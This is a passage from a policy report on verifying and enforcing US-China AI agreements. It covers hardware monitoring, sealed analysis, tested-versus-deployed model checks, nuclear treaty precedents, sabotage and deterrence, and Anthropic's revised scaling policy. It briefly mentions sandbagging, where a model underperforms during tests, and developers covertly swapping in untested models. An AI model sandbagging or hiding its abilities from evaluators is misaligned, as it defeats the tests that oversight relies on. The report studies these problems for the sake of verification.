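They found that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, while others would need large investments in equipment. Detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years. Near-term research and policy changes could make later verification cheaper and less risky for the states that accept it.

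The assumptions make the technical conclusion more robust, but the five years start only when governments begin a serious effort. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading approach to monitoring hardware, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for a wider group of methods in 2025. If serious work started in 2027, the estimated five years would end in 2032.

Small pilots have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's trial of network taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. One rack does not show that the method would work at a site with 30,000 chips, and Amodo has an interest in promoting a technology it builds. Lucid Computing has equipped H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures,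 which makes the trial more informative than a demonstration by the developer.

MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research says that simpler inspections to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras could begin almost immediately if states agreed to them. An agreement could start with visits and interviews and add automatic checks later, but until then states would be much less sure what the chips were running.

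On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers set out a common vocabulary for these choices in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They propose turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims and describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the methods above, audits and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic evidence and repeated computation under proof, and monitoring equipment in data centres under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

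A joint paper by researchers could give officials from both countries a shared starting point, though it does not commit either government. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work together on the technical details.

### What access can give away

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a state that sees enough of its rival's forces to confirm compliance may also see weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. Daley applies their argument to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar worry in 1963, when they could not agree on how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed.

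A data centre holds several kinds of secret. Stolen weights would give a rival the model, and stolen training code would show the rival how to build a better one. Power readings might reveal when a large run started and how long it lasted. An inspector beside a server might also be able to plant a device in it.

An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to reveal cheating but not enough to reveal important secrets. Suppose a site sends power readings to a foreign inspector, who needs at least one a minute to distinguish training from ordinary use. Suppose also that one reading a second would reveal details of the model's design. Any interval up to a minute would then suit both sides, provided it was long enough to keep those details hidden.

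Daley argues that better AI analysis makes the problem worse, because it finds both more violations and more secrets in the same data. In the example, a better program might detect training from one reading an hour but also infer the model's design from one a minute, so the old arrangement would no longer be safe for the inspected state. The two sides could still agree on one reading every half hour. Agreement would become impossible only if the analysis improved more at finding secrets than at finding violations, so that, for instance, even one reading every two hours revealed the design.

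Daley is therefore right when access is fixed, but better analysis need not shrink the room for agreement if the parties can reduce access. Politics may prevent this. Daley expects domestic opponents to use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, and a government under that pressure might insist on readings every minute even though it no longer needed them. A government that keeps today's readings can also analyse them again with better tools in ten years. Nuclear inspectors reduce this risk by examining some equipment logs on site under the owner's supervision, and AI inspectors could do the same.

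The main technical reply is to run the analysis on all the data but release almost no information from it. An article in Lawfare explains that one side can run agreed code on its private data and prove the result without showing the other side the data. A sealed system that gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers releases 1,000 bits. The weights of a model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 3.2 trillion bits, so no improvement in analysis could reconstruct them from the answers alone.

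Dong says in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The underlying mathematics supports this, but applying it to months of work on thousands of chips is a much larger task. The sealed system must also run on hardware that neither side has secretly altered. One way to achieve this is a trusted cluster, where the inspecting side would supply and guard the chips, while the inspected side would control the room around them and everything that left it.

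The progress in analysis that worries Daley could also make inspections more thorough and less revealing. Human inspectors need to see interim results to decide what to examine next, and they remember what they have seen. An AI auditor could work inside the sealed system, follow up anything suspicious and then have its memory erased. Baker and colleagues do not know when AI systems will be reliable enough for this.

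Sealed analysis has limits because a single answer can itself be a secret. A government might refuse to confirm that its model could disable a particular air-defence system, however well the weights were protected. Technology also cannot create a reason to join. Daley points out that a state expecting a lasting advantage from a lead in AI would have little interest in warning its rivals, even if the checks were perfectly private.

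### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

A release rule usually requires a narrower claim than a limit on training does. The developer must show that it ran the specified tests honestly on a particular model, and that it is releasing that model. Inspectors can check this without accounting for every chip in the country, because other computing at the site would not make the claim false.

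A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model for testing. To prevent this, the developer would give the testers a hash of the weights before the tests began, and the testing system would confirm that the weights it loaded had the same hash. If the developer saw the questions in advance, it could train the model to pass, so the testers would need to keep them secret. Confidential Computing can protect both the weights and the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that works on privacy technology.

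Comparing the tested model with the released one is easiest when the developer publishes the weights, although open-weight models are also the hardest to withdraw. Anyone can download the file, compute its hash and see whether it matches the hash in the test report. This check needs no new hardware and no permission from the developer or its government.

Outsiders see only a hosted model's answers. Chips with secure boot could sign a statement that they had loaded the tested weights. Alternatively, inspectors could take a random sample of recorded requests, run them on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. If the developer used a different model for 1 per cent of requests, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those requests. Chips can give slightly different answers to the same request, but Baker and colleagues think developers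 could control this variation with little overhead when running a finished model.

The sample has to come from a complete record. A developer might send safety questions to the tested model and everything else to a stronger one, or give the stronger model only to the army. Test questions sent through the public website would not reveal either practice. Inspectors would need records from the servers and some assurance that those records covered every server.

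Developers also have honest reasons to change a model. They fix faults, train it further and compress it to save money, and each change produces a new hash. Requiring full testing every time would discourage repairs, but ignoring small changes would let a developer restore a dangerous ability after passing. The rule would have to specify which changes need a short retest and which a full one. It would also have to cover the tools and filters around the model, because these affect what users can do with it but are not part of the weights.

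Verification takes more work if the rule covers internal use. Amodo gives the example of a company proving that the model it uses for its own research has passed certain tests. The company could prove this for one model while also running an untested one. To show that it used no untested model on a large scale, it would have to account for nearly all its computing, which would raise the same problems of efficiency and missing records as in the training example.

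A regulator dealing with a domestic company could do without much of this equipment. MIRI notes that domestic companies tend to be less hostile and less willing to break the law than a rival state. The European Commission can already demand access to a model, so its experts could watch the company compute the hash, run the tests themselves on the company's servers, and return without warning to check which model was in use. A determined company could still deceive them by altering its systems, but it would risk a fine and need its engineers to keep quiet.

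For checks between rival states, MIRI expects minimal versions of the secure testing tools to be available soon, but doubts that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. The tests themselves may also be inadequate. MIRI judges that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to measure them. A hash can prove that the right model was tested, but it can't rule out sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open problems.

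## How states have responded to secret treaty breaches

No treaty yet limits how states train AI models, so the precedents for responding to a secret breach come from treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In the four cases below, early discovery did not lead to a better outcome. The outcome depended more on what other states were able and willing to do next.

### Four secret programmes

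The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. The Soviet Union hid much of its programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, and much of the equipment they used would have looked normal in a vaccine factory.

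In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When American officials asked about the deaths, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Convincing evidence of a secret biological weapons programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments raised the matter privately, partly to avoid undermining the reforming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They secured visits to four sites in 1991, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. But the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

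Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the 1980s the agency's inspectors regularly visited the declared parts of a nuclear complex near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the United States began bombing Iraq in January 1991, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

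The inspectors could look for these sites because Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council had made access a condition of the ceasefire. Even then, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at a team photographing lorries carrying away enrichment equipment. The inspectors went on to dismantle the programme. But the war was fought over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, so the case is poor evidence that states would fight to end a secret breach.

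The failure in Iraq led the IAEA to adopt the Additional Protocol in 1997, which strengthened its inspection rights. States that accept the protocol must declare more of their nuclear activities. Inspectors can ask to visit undeclared places at short notice and test dust for traces of nuclear material.

Inspectors caught North Korea much sooner. They began work there in 1992, and the government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount. Chemical analysis suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed what appeared to be hidden waste stores. When the IAEA asked to inspect these in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

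The United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate South Korea, so it negotiated a freeze on plutonium production instead. The freeze collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. UN sanctions since then have not stopped the programme.

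Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, while the United States was threatening air strikes. A sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people 24 days earlier. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states destroyed under international supervision. Inspectors soon reported gaps in the declaration, and in 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people. The United States hit a Syrian airbase with missiles three days later, and attacked other sites with Britain and France in 2018. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors gained wide access only after the government fell in December 2024.

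| Case | Time before strong evidence emerged | Source of the evidence | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years | A senior defector | Private pressure and a few visits | Russia admitted the programme but kept its military laboratories closed |
| Iraq, nuclear | About 10 years | Inspections after a lost war | Forced dismantling | The programme ended |
| North Korea, plutonium | Months after inspections began | Chemical analysis and satellite images | A negotiated freeze, then sanctions | Nuclear weapons |
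| Syria, chemical | About a year after joining | Gaps in the declaration, then new attacks | Air strikes and loss of voting rights | The government kept some of its capability until it fell |

North Korea is the state that ended up with nuclear weapons, even though inspectors caught it fastest. Iraq hid its programme for about a decade, then lost it completely because other states had defeated its army and could send inspectors anywhere. Earlier detection gives other governments more time to respond, but North Korea correctly judged that they would not go to war.

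### Three inspections or seven

Before a state can respond to a breach, it has to decide how much doubt it will accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the places where suspicious tremors began. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

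Suppose that 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year and five are secret tests. If inspectors choose which ones to visit at random, three visits have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55 per cent chance. The chances would be higher if inspectors could rank the tremors by how suspicious they looked. Even seven visits would not have made Washington certain of finding a test, but three would have given Moscow some reason to fear discovery.

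The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so agreeing on five visits might not have saved the ban. The treaty they signed later that year covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, and both countries carried out hundreds more of them. An AI treaty could similarly limit only data centres large enough for satellites to find, and states might then move their most sensitive training to smaller sites.

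### How good is the nuclear record?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: those that stop more states from acquiring weapons, those that limited American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those that ban testing. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. States made at most a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, and the systems detected all of them.

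Weaker systems, such as the IAEA's original inspections, did worse. Those inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, as in Iraq. According to Baker, in every such case the state abandoned the programme or others discovered it before it had produced a weapon. But North Korea shows that discovering a programme that early may not be enough to stop it.

Detecting three attempts to cheat out of three is weak evidence that a system's true detection rate is close to 100 per cent. If a system detects each attempt with probability p, it detects all three with probability p<sup>3</sup>, so a system that catches only half of all attempts would still have a perfect record 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5<sup>3</sup>).

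A second weakness is that the record omits undiscovered breaches. Anyone counting known violations in 1978 would have counted the Soviet Union as compliant, despite its secret biological programme. Time reduces this problem, because secrets tend to come out through defectors, accidents and changes of government. The Additional Protocol is nearly 30 years old, so a breach from its first decade that lasted as long as the Soviet one would probably have been discovered by now, but a recent breach might not have been.

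The Additional Protocol, the strongest inspection system, is voluntary, and the states that accept it may also be those least inclined to cheat. North Korea never accepted it, nor did Syria under Bashar al-Assad, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The protocol's good record therefore comes partly from countries such as Japan and Canada, which probably had no secret weapons programme. An AI treaty would have the same problem if the states that most worried their rivals could choose weaker inspections.

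Even so, the history gives some support to starting with an imperfect system. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspections to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons at first covered only research reactors and later all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker recommends that states build a limited system for AI with the legal authority to expand, so that they can close gaps quickly once they have the political will. Governments found that will in the nuclear case after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in secret, and they might also need a serious failure before they strengthened an AI system.

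### Where AI fits among these technologies

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose two tests of how hard a technology is to control by treaty. The first is whether outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they cannot, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is how widely the technology is used across the civilian economy and the armed forces, because wider use means an inspector could learn more about things unrelated to the treaty. Arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to identify, because the treaty then needs close inspections that no state wants to allow.

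An intercontinental missile is easy to recognise and has little civilian use. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, but most countries handle it at only a few sites, so inspectors can examine those sites closely without exposing much else. Biological research is harder to inspect because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and the industry is large.

AI does badly on both tests, because the same chips can train a customer service model or a military one, and companies, hospitals and armed forces all use the resulting models. A War on the Rocks article on US-China talks (2026) describes the same two obstacles: states would struggle to detect cheating and would not want to disclose what their systems can do.

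The answer also depends on what a treaty covers. A ban on "military AI" would affect every part of an army and much of the economy. A limit on very large training runs would cover far fewer sites, all of which need specialised chips that inspectors can count. Such a limit would put AI somewhere between nuclear and biological technology. Sealed analysis could move it closer to nuclear by exposing fewer of a site's secrets.

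### What other states could do

Public disclosure is the easiest response to a secret AI programme. It could embarrass the government responsible, alert companies that had unknowingly supplied the project and prompt some of its staff to leave. But the accusing government may have to reveal how it found out. Disclosure could also start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent, since a third country that learns of one secret programme has a reason to begin its own.

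The Soviet case offers some support for speaking privately first. The Soviet Union denied public accusations in 1980 but agreed to visits after Britain and the United States raised the matter privately in 1990. By then, however, the two countries had a well-informed defector and were dealing with a different Soviet leader, so the privacy may not have made the difference.

States could respond to a breach with sanctions. The Security Council can make these binding on every UN member, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them. A coalition could impose sanctions without the Council, though sanctions on an economy the size of China's would also hurt the countries imposing them. North Korea, a poor country with few trading partners, has kept its nuclear programme through two decades of sanctions, so a country with a larger economy might well keep its AI programme if it thought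 AI was as important to its survival.

Denying chips is a more specific penalty. According to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, the American restrictions of November 2026 have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. But China already faces these restrictions without having broken any AI treaty. A threatened penalty can deter a breach only if it would not be imposed anyway, and the United States has already imposed much of this one. The United States could instead offer to relax the controls if China complied and threaten to restore them if China cheated, which would give China something to lose.

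Sabotage could delay a programme without an open attack. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran blamed Israel. Within a week Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, the highest level it had reached. Sabotaging AI training may not gain much time either. After a power cut, developers lose only the work since the last checkpoint. If saboteurs destroyed 30 per cent of a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100 chips on the first day of a 145-day run, the remaining chips could finish in about 207 days, a delay of two months.

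Military force has had mixed results. An attack can destroy equipment but make it harder to know what remains. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret enrichment work. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made the government more determined to build one. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the country's highly enriched uranium was.

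A trained AI model would be harder to destroy by bombing than a reactor. The weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Destroying the data centre would limit how widely the state could use the model and how quickly it could train another, but copies could survive elsewhere.

### MIRI's proposal for enforcement

MIRI's draft treaty would allow its members to use most of these measures, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions and possibly going as far as destroying AI infrastructure. Members could act against other members that cheated and against states that refused to join and have their chips monitored.

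A member of MIRI's staff calls this approach "verification at gunpoint". The other members would demand more intrusive inspections if ordinary ones did not give them enough confidence, and a state that still could not satisfy them would face attack. MIRI expects governments to accept this if they come to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but acknowledges that they do not believe it today.

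The draft is also meant to keep cheats from making progress. Developers would have to report any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, together with its code, and inspectors would check that the code used only approved methods. This would prevent a secret team from testing a new method at large scale on monitored chips. MIRI also discusses, but does not endorse, a supervised "shadow" project. It would use as many chips as a secret project might have, so that governments could estimate what the secret project had achieved, but it could itself create the danger that the treaty is supposed to prevent.

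Whether the military threat makes sense depends mainly on how bad superintelligence would be. Suppose an attack would cause a war with harm W, while the secret programme would cause harm D if nobody stopped it. If the attackers think the programme exists with probability p, and an attack would be certain to end it, attacking reduces the expected harm only when

pD > W, or equivalently D > W / p.

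At 60 per cent confidence, D must be more than 1.7 times W, and at 5 per cent, more than 20 times W. A government that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction might think D is large enough in both cases, so it might attack on weak evidence. A government that expects superintelligence to give a rival a military advantage might reject an attack even with perfect evidence, so its threat to attack would not be very credible.

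The Iraq war of 2003 is a warning about the second danger. The United States and Britain accused Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons and reviving its nuclear programme. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002, and by March the IAEA had reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. Their own investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq's earlier deceptions had made its denials hard to believe, and any state would find it very hard to prove that it has no hidden site.

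### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no state would expect such a bid to work. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the great powers are already close to this position, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt.

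The sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference, such as a cyberattack that degrades a training run. If that failed, rivals could openly attack power plants or data centres, first with cyberattacks and then with weapons. The proposal recommends that states agree in advance on the order of these steps and keep data centres away from cities to reduce the risk of a wider war.

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which stops an action from succeeding, from deterrence by punishment, which penalises a state for trying. MAIM works mostly by denial. A government might risk sanctions to gain a decisive advantage, but it has little reason to spend billions on a project that its rivals will ruin.

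One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a state would have to act before the harm occurred, based on its judgement of how close its rival was to dominance. States have no agreed way to measure this. Beijing might see a commercial training run in the United States as a bid for dominance, and each side could think the other had attacked without cause.

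Nuclear weapons also make the later steps very dangerous. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, or the United States bombed one in Inner Mongolia, the victim would have to decide how to respond without knowing whether more attacks were coming. Supporters can reply that covert sabotage would usually make bombing unnecessary and that both sides would want to avoid a nuclear war. But that restraint also weakens the threat, because a state that expected its rival to stop at cyberattacks could prepare for them with backups, isolated networks and its own power supply.

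Rivals would also have to respond in time. A hidden cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents could finish a very large training run in about 29 days. Syria took 24 days to join the chemical weapons treaty under the threat of air strikes, whereas North Korea's freeze came 20 months after the IAEA asked to inspect its waste stores. Even a 24-day response would be in time only if other states discovered the run in its first five days. They would have longer if they found the site during construction, or if the programme had fewer chips.

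MAIM is therefore more useful against large, visible projects than against covert state programmes, because rivals cannot sabotage a site they have not found. The threat of sabotage also gives governments another reason to hide their sites or build them underground.

### Where US-China talks stand

The United States and China have not come close to agreeing on measures of this kind. Their first formal talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments did agree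 in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In spring 2026, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived interest in wider talks.

China and the United States began a new AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

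In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. An exchange of practices would not oblige either country to adopt them, but it could help the two governments agree on what tests should measure.

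Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI start major military action by itself. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A promise about who makes military decisions is also much harder to check than a limit on chips, because the evidence would be in orders and software that no army wants to show.

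Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also says he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a declaration on reducing nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

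According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, both sides had confirmed before the summit that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did. In early December, the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

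Before an incident channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, the analyst Paul Triolo told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the messages. By mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

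War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding between rivals, and notes that neither includes verification or enforcement. The best-known example is the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for.

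An incident channel cannot verify compliance because each government decides what to report. If Beijing reported nothing for a year, Washington could not tell whether China had no incidents, missed them or kept them secret. A government would be especially unlikely to report an accident in a programme whose existence it denied. The channel could still make a false accusation less likely to end in an attack. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital network in the other, officials could ask whether it was an accident before treating it as an act of war.

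## Whether the burden falls on the wrong actors

Critics of release rules often treat three claims as one: that compliant developers pay more than others, that they fall behind as a result, and that the total risk from AI therefore rises. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can pay for tests and keep its lead, or lose its lead to a rival that is no more dangerous.

### What testing and delay cost

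In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards it calls ASL-3, which include filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security for the model weights. Anthropic (2026) describes the costs as reasonable but gives no figure. It expects stronger protection to be much harder for one company to achieve alone. It cites a RAND report which found that the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable hacking organisations, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

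Delay can cost a developer more than the safeguards. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

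Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. Investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of its cost, because the shares had been on sale for only 11 days and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

The same requirements could burden small companies more. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* argues that mandatory review before release would favour large, well-funded developers. If testing a model cost $5 million, a company with a turnover of $40 billion would spend about 0.01 per cent of it, while one with a turnover of $50 million would spend 10 per cent.

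A compute threshold exempts most small companies. The 69 million chip-hours needed for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost $138 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, and the tests would add less than 4 per cent to that. A rule based on a model's abilities could apply to much smaller developers, for whom the cost of testing would matter more.

### Late releases and slower research

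Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that David Sacks, the former "AI czar", estimates that the US leads China by six to nine months and warns that overregulation could lose it that lead. How much a release rule would shorten the lead depends on what the rule delays.

If every new model has to wait 30 days for a review, and the developer trains the next model in the meantime, each release comes a month late but the interval between releases stays the same. A public lead of seven and a half months falls to six and a half and stays there, while the developer's lead inside its own laboratory need not change.

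Delays add up if they hold back the research itself. Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. If a company produced such a model every six months and did no other research while it waited, a 75-day wait would set it back 150 days a year. It could lose its whole lead in under two years to a rival that did not wait. The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which on the same assumptions would set it back at most 28 days a year.

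Slowing the American industry might also slow its rivals. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports an argument that China's advances depend closely on the pace of progress in the United States. The argument is plausible for developers who distil American models, since they would have to wait longer for each new model to copy, but less convincing for a state programme with its own researchers and chips.

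### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic is the best-known case of a developer changing its safety policy because it feared falling behind competitors. In September 2023 the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models became dangerously capable before adequate safeguards were ready. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

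Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The decision is therefore evidence of what Anthropic feared, not evidence that caution had already put it behind competitors. Competition was only one of its reasons. The company had also found that it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it thought federal safety rules were unlikely.

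The old pledge was less firm than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, describes an escape clause that at first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A later version allowed this if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of that post recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

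Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has a clear lead. It also promises to match its competitors if all those with such models can make a strong safety case. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not keep up, but now starts from weaker ones and tightens them if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead. The change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, which Anthropic expects to happen often.

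Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came to see it more favourably, because the company kept its existing safeguards and the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports the harsher view that safety commitments from AI companies are now worth nothing.

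In April Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and the July version keeps this. The November delay did not depend on what competitors did, but it lasted six weeks, which is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause.

The episode is a stronger argument for a common rule than for no rule. Anthropic's complaint was that its pledge bound only Anthropic, and a rule covering its competitors would remove much of that problem. The company recommends that outside bodies oversee all relevant frontier developers. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for such oversight.

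### Why a closing rival reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the pressure that Anthropic describes. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level q, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − q wins. Its AI succeeds with probability q and causes a disaster with probability 1 − q.

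Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level q, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below q − Δ. Winning that way is worth about q − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth q(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to cut its safety as long as

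q − Δ ≤ q(1 − e), or equivalently q ≤ Δ / e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ / e, where Δ is its lead, unless the lead is large enough for complete safety. With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, it chooses 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the rival closes half the gap, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent, even though the leader's values have not changed.

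The model contains no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose there are two teams, with the original lead of 0.4, and a rule requires a safety level of at least 0.7.

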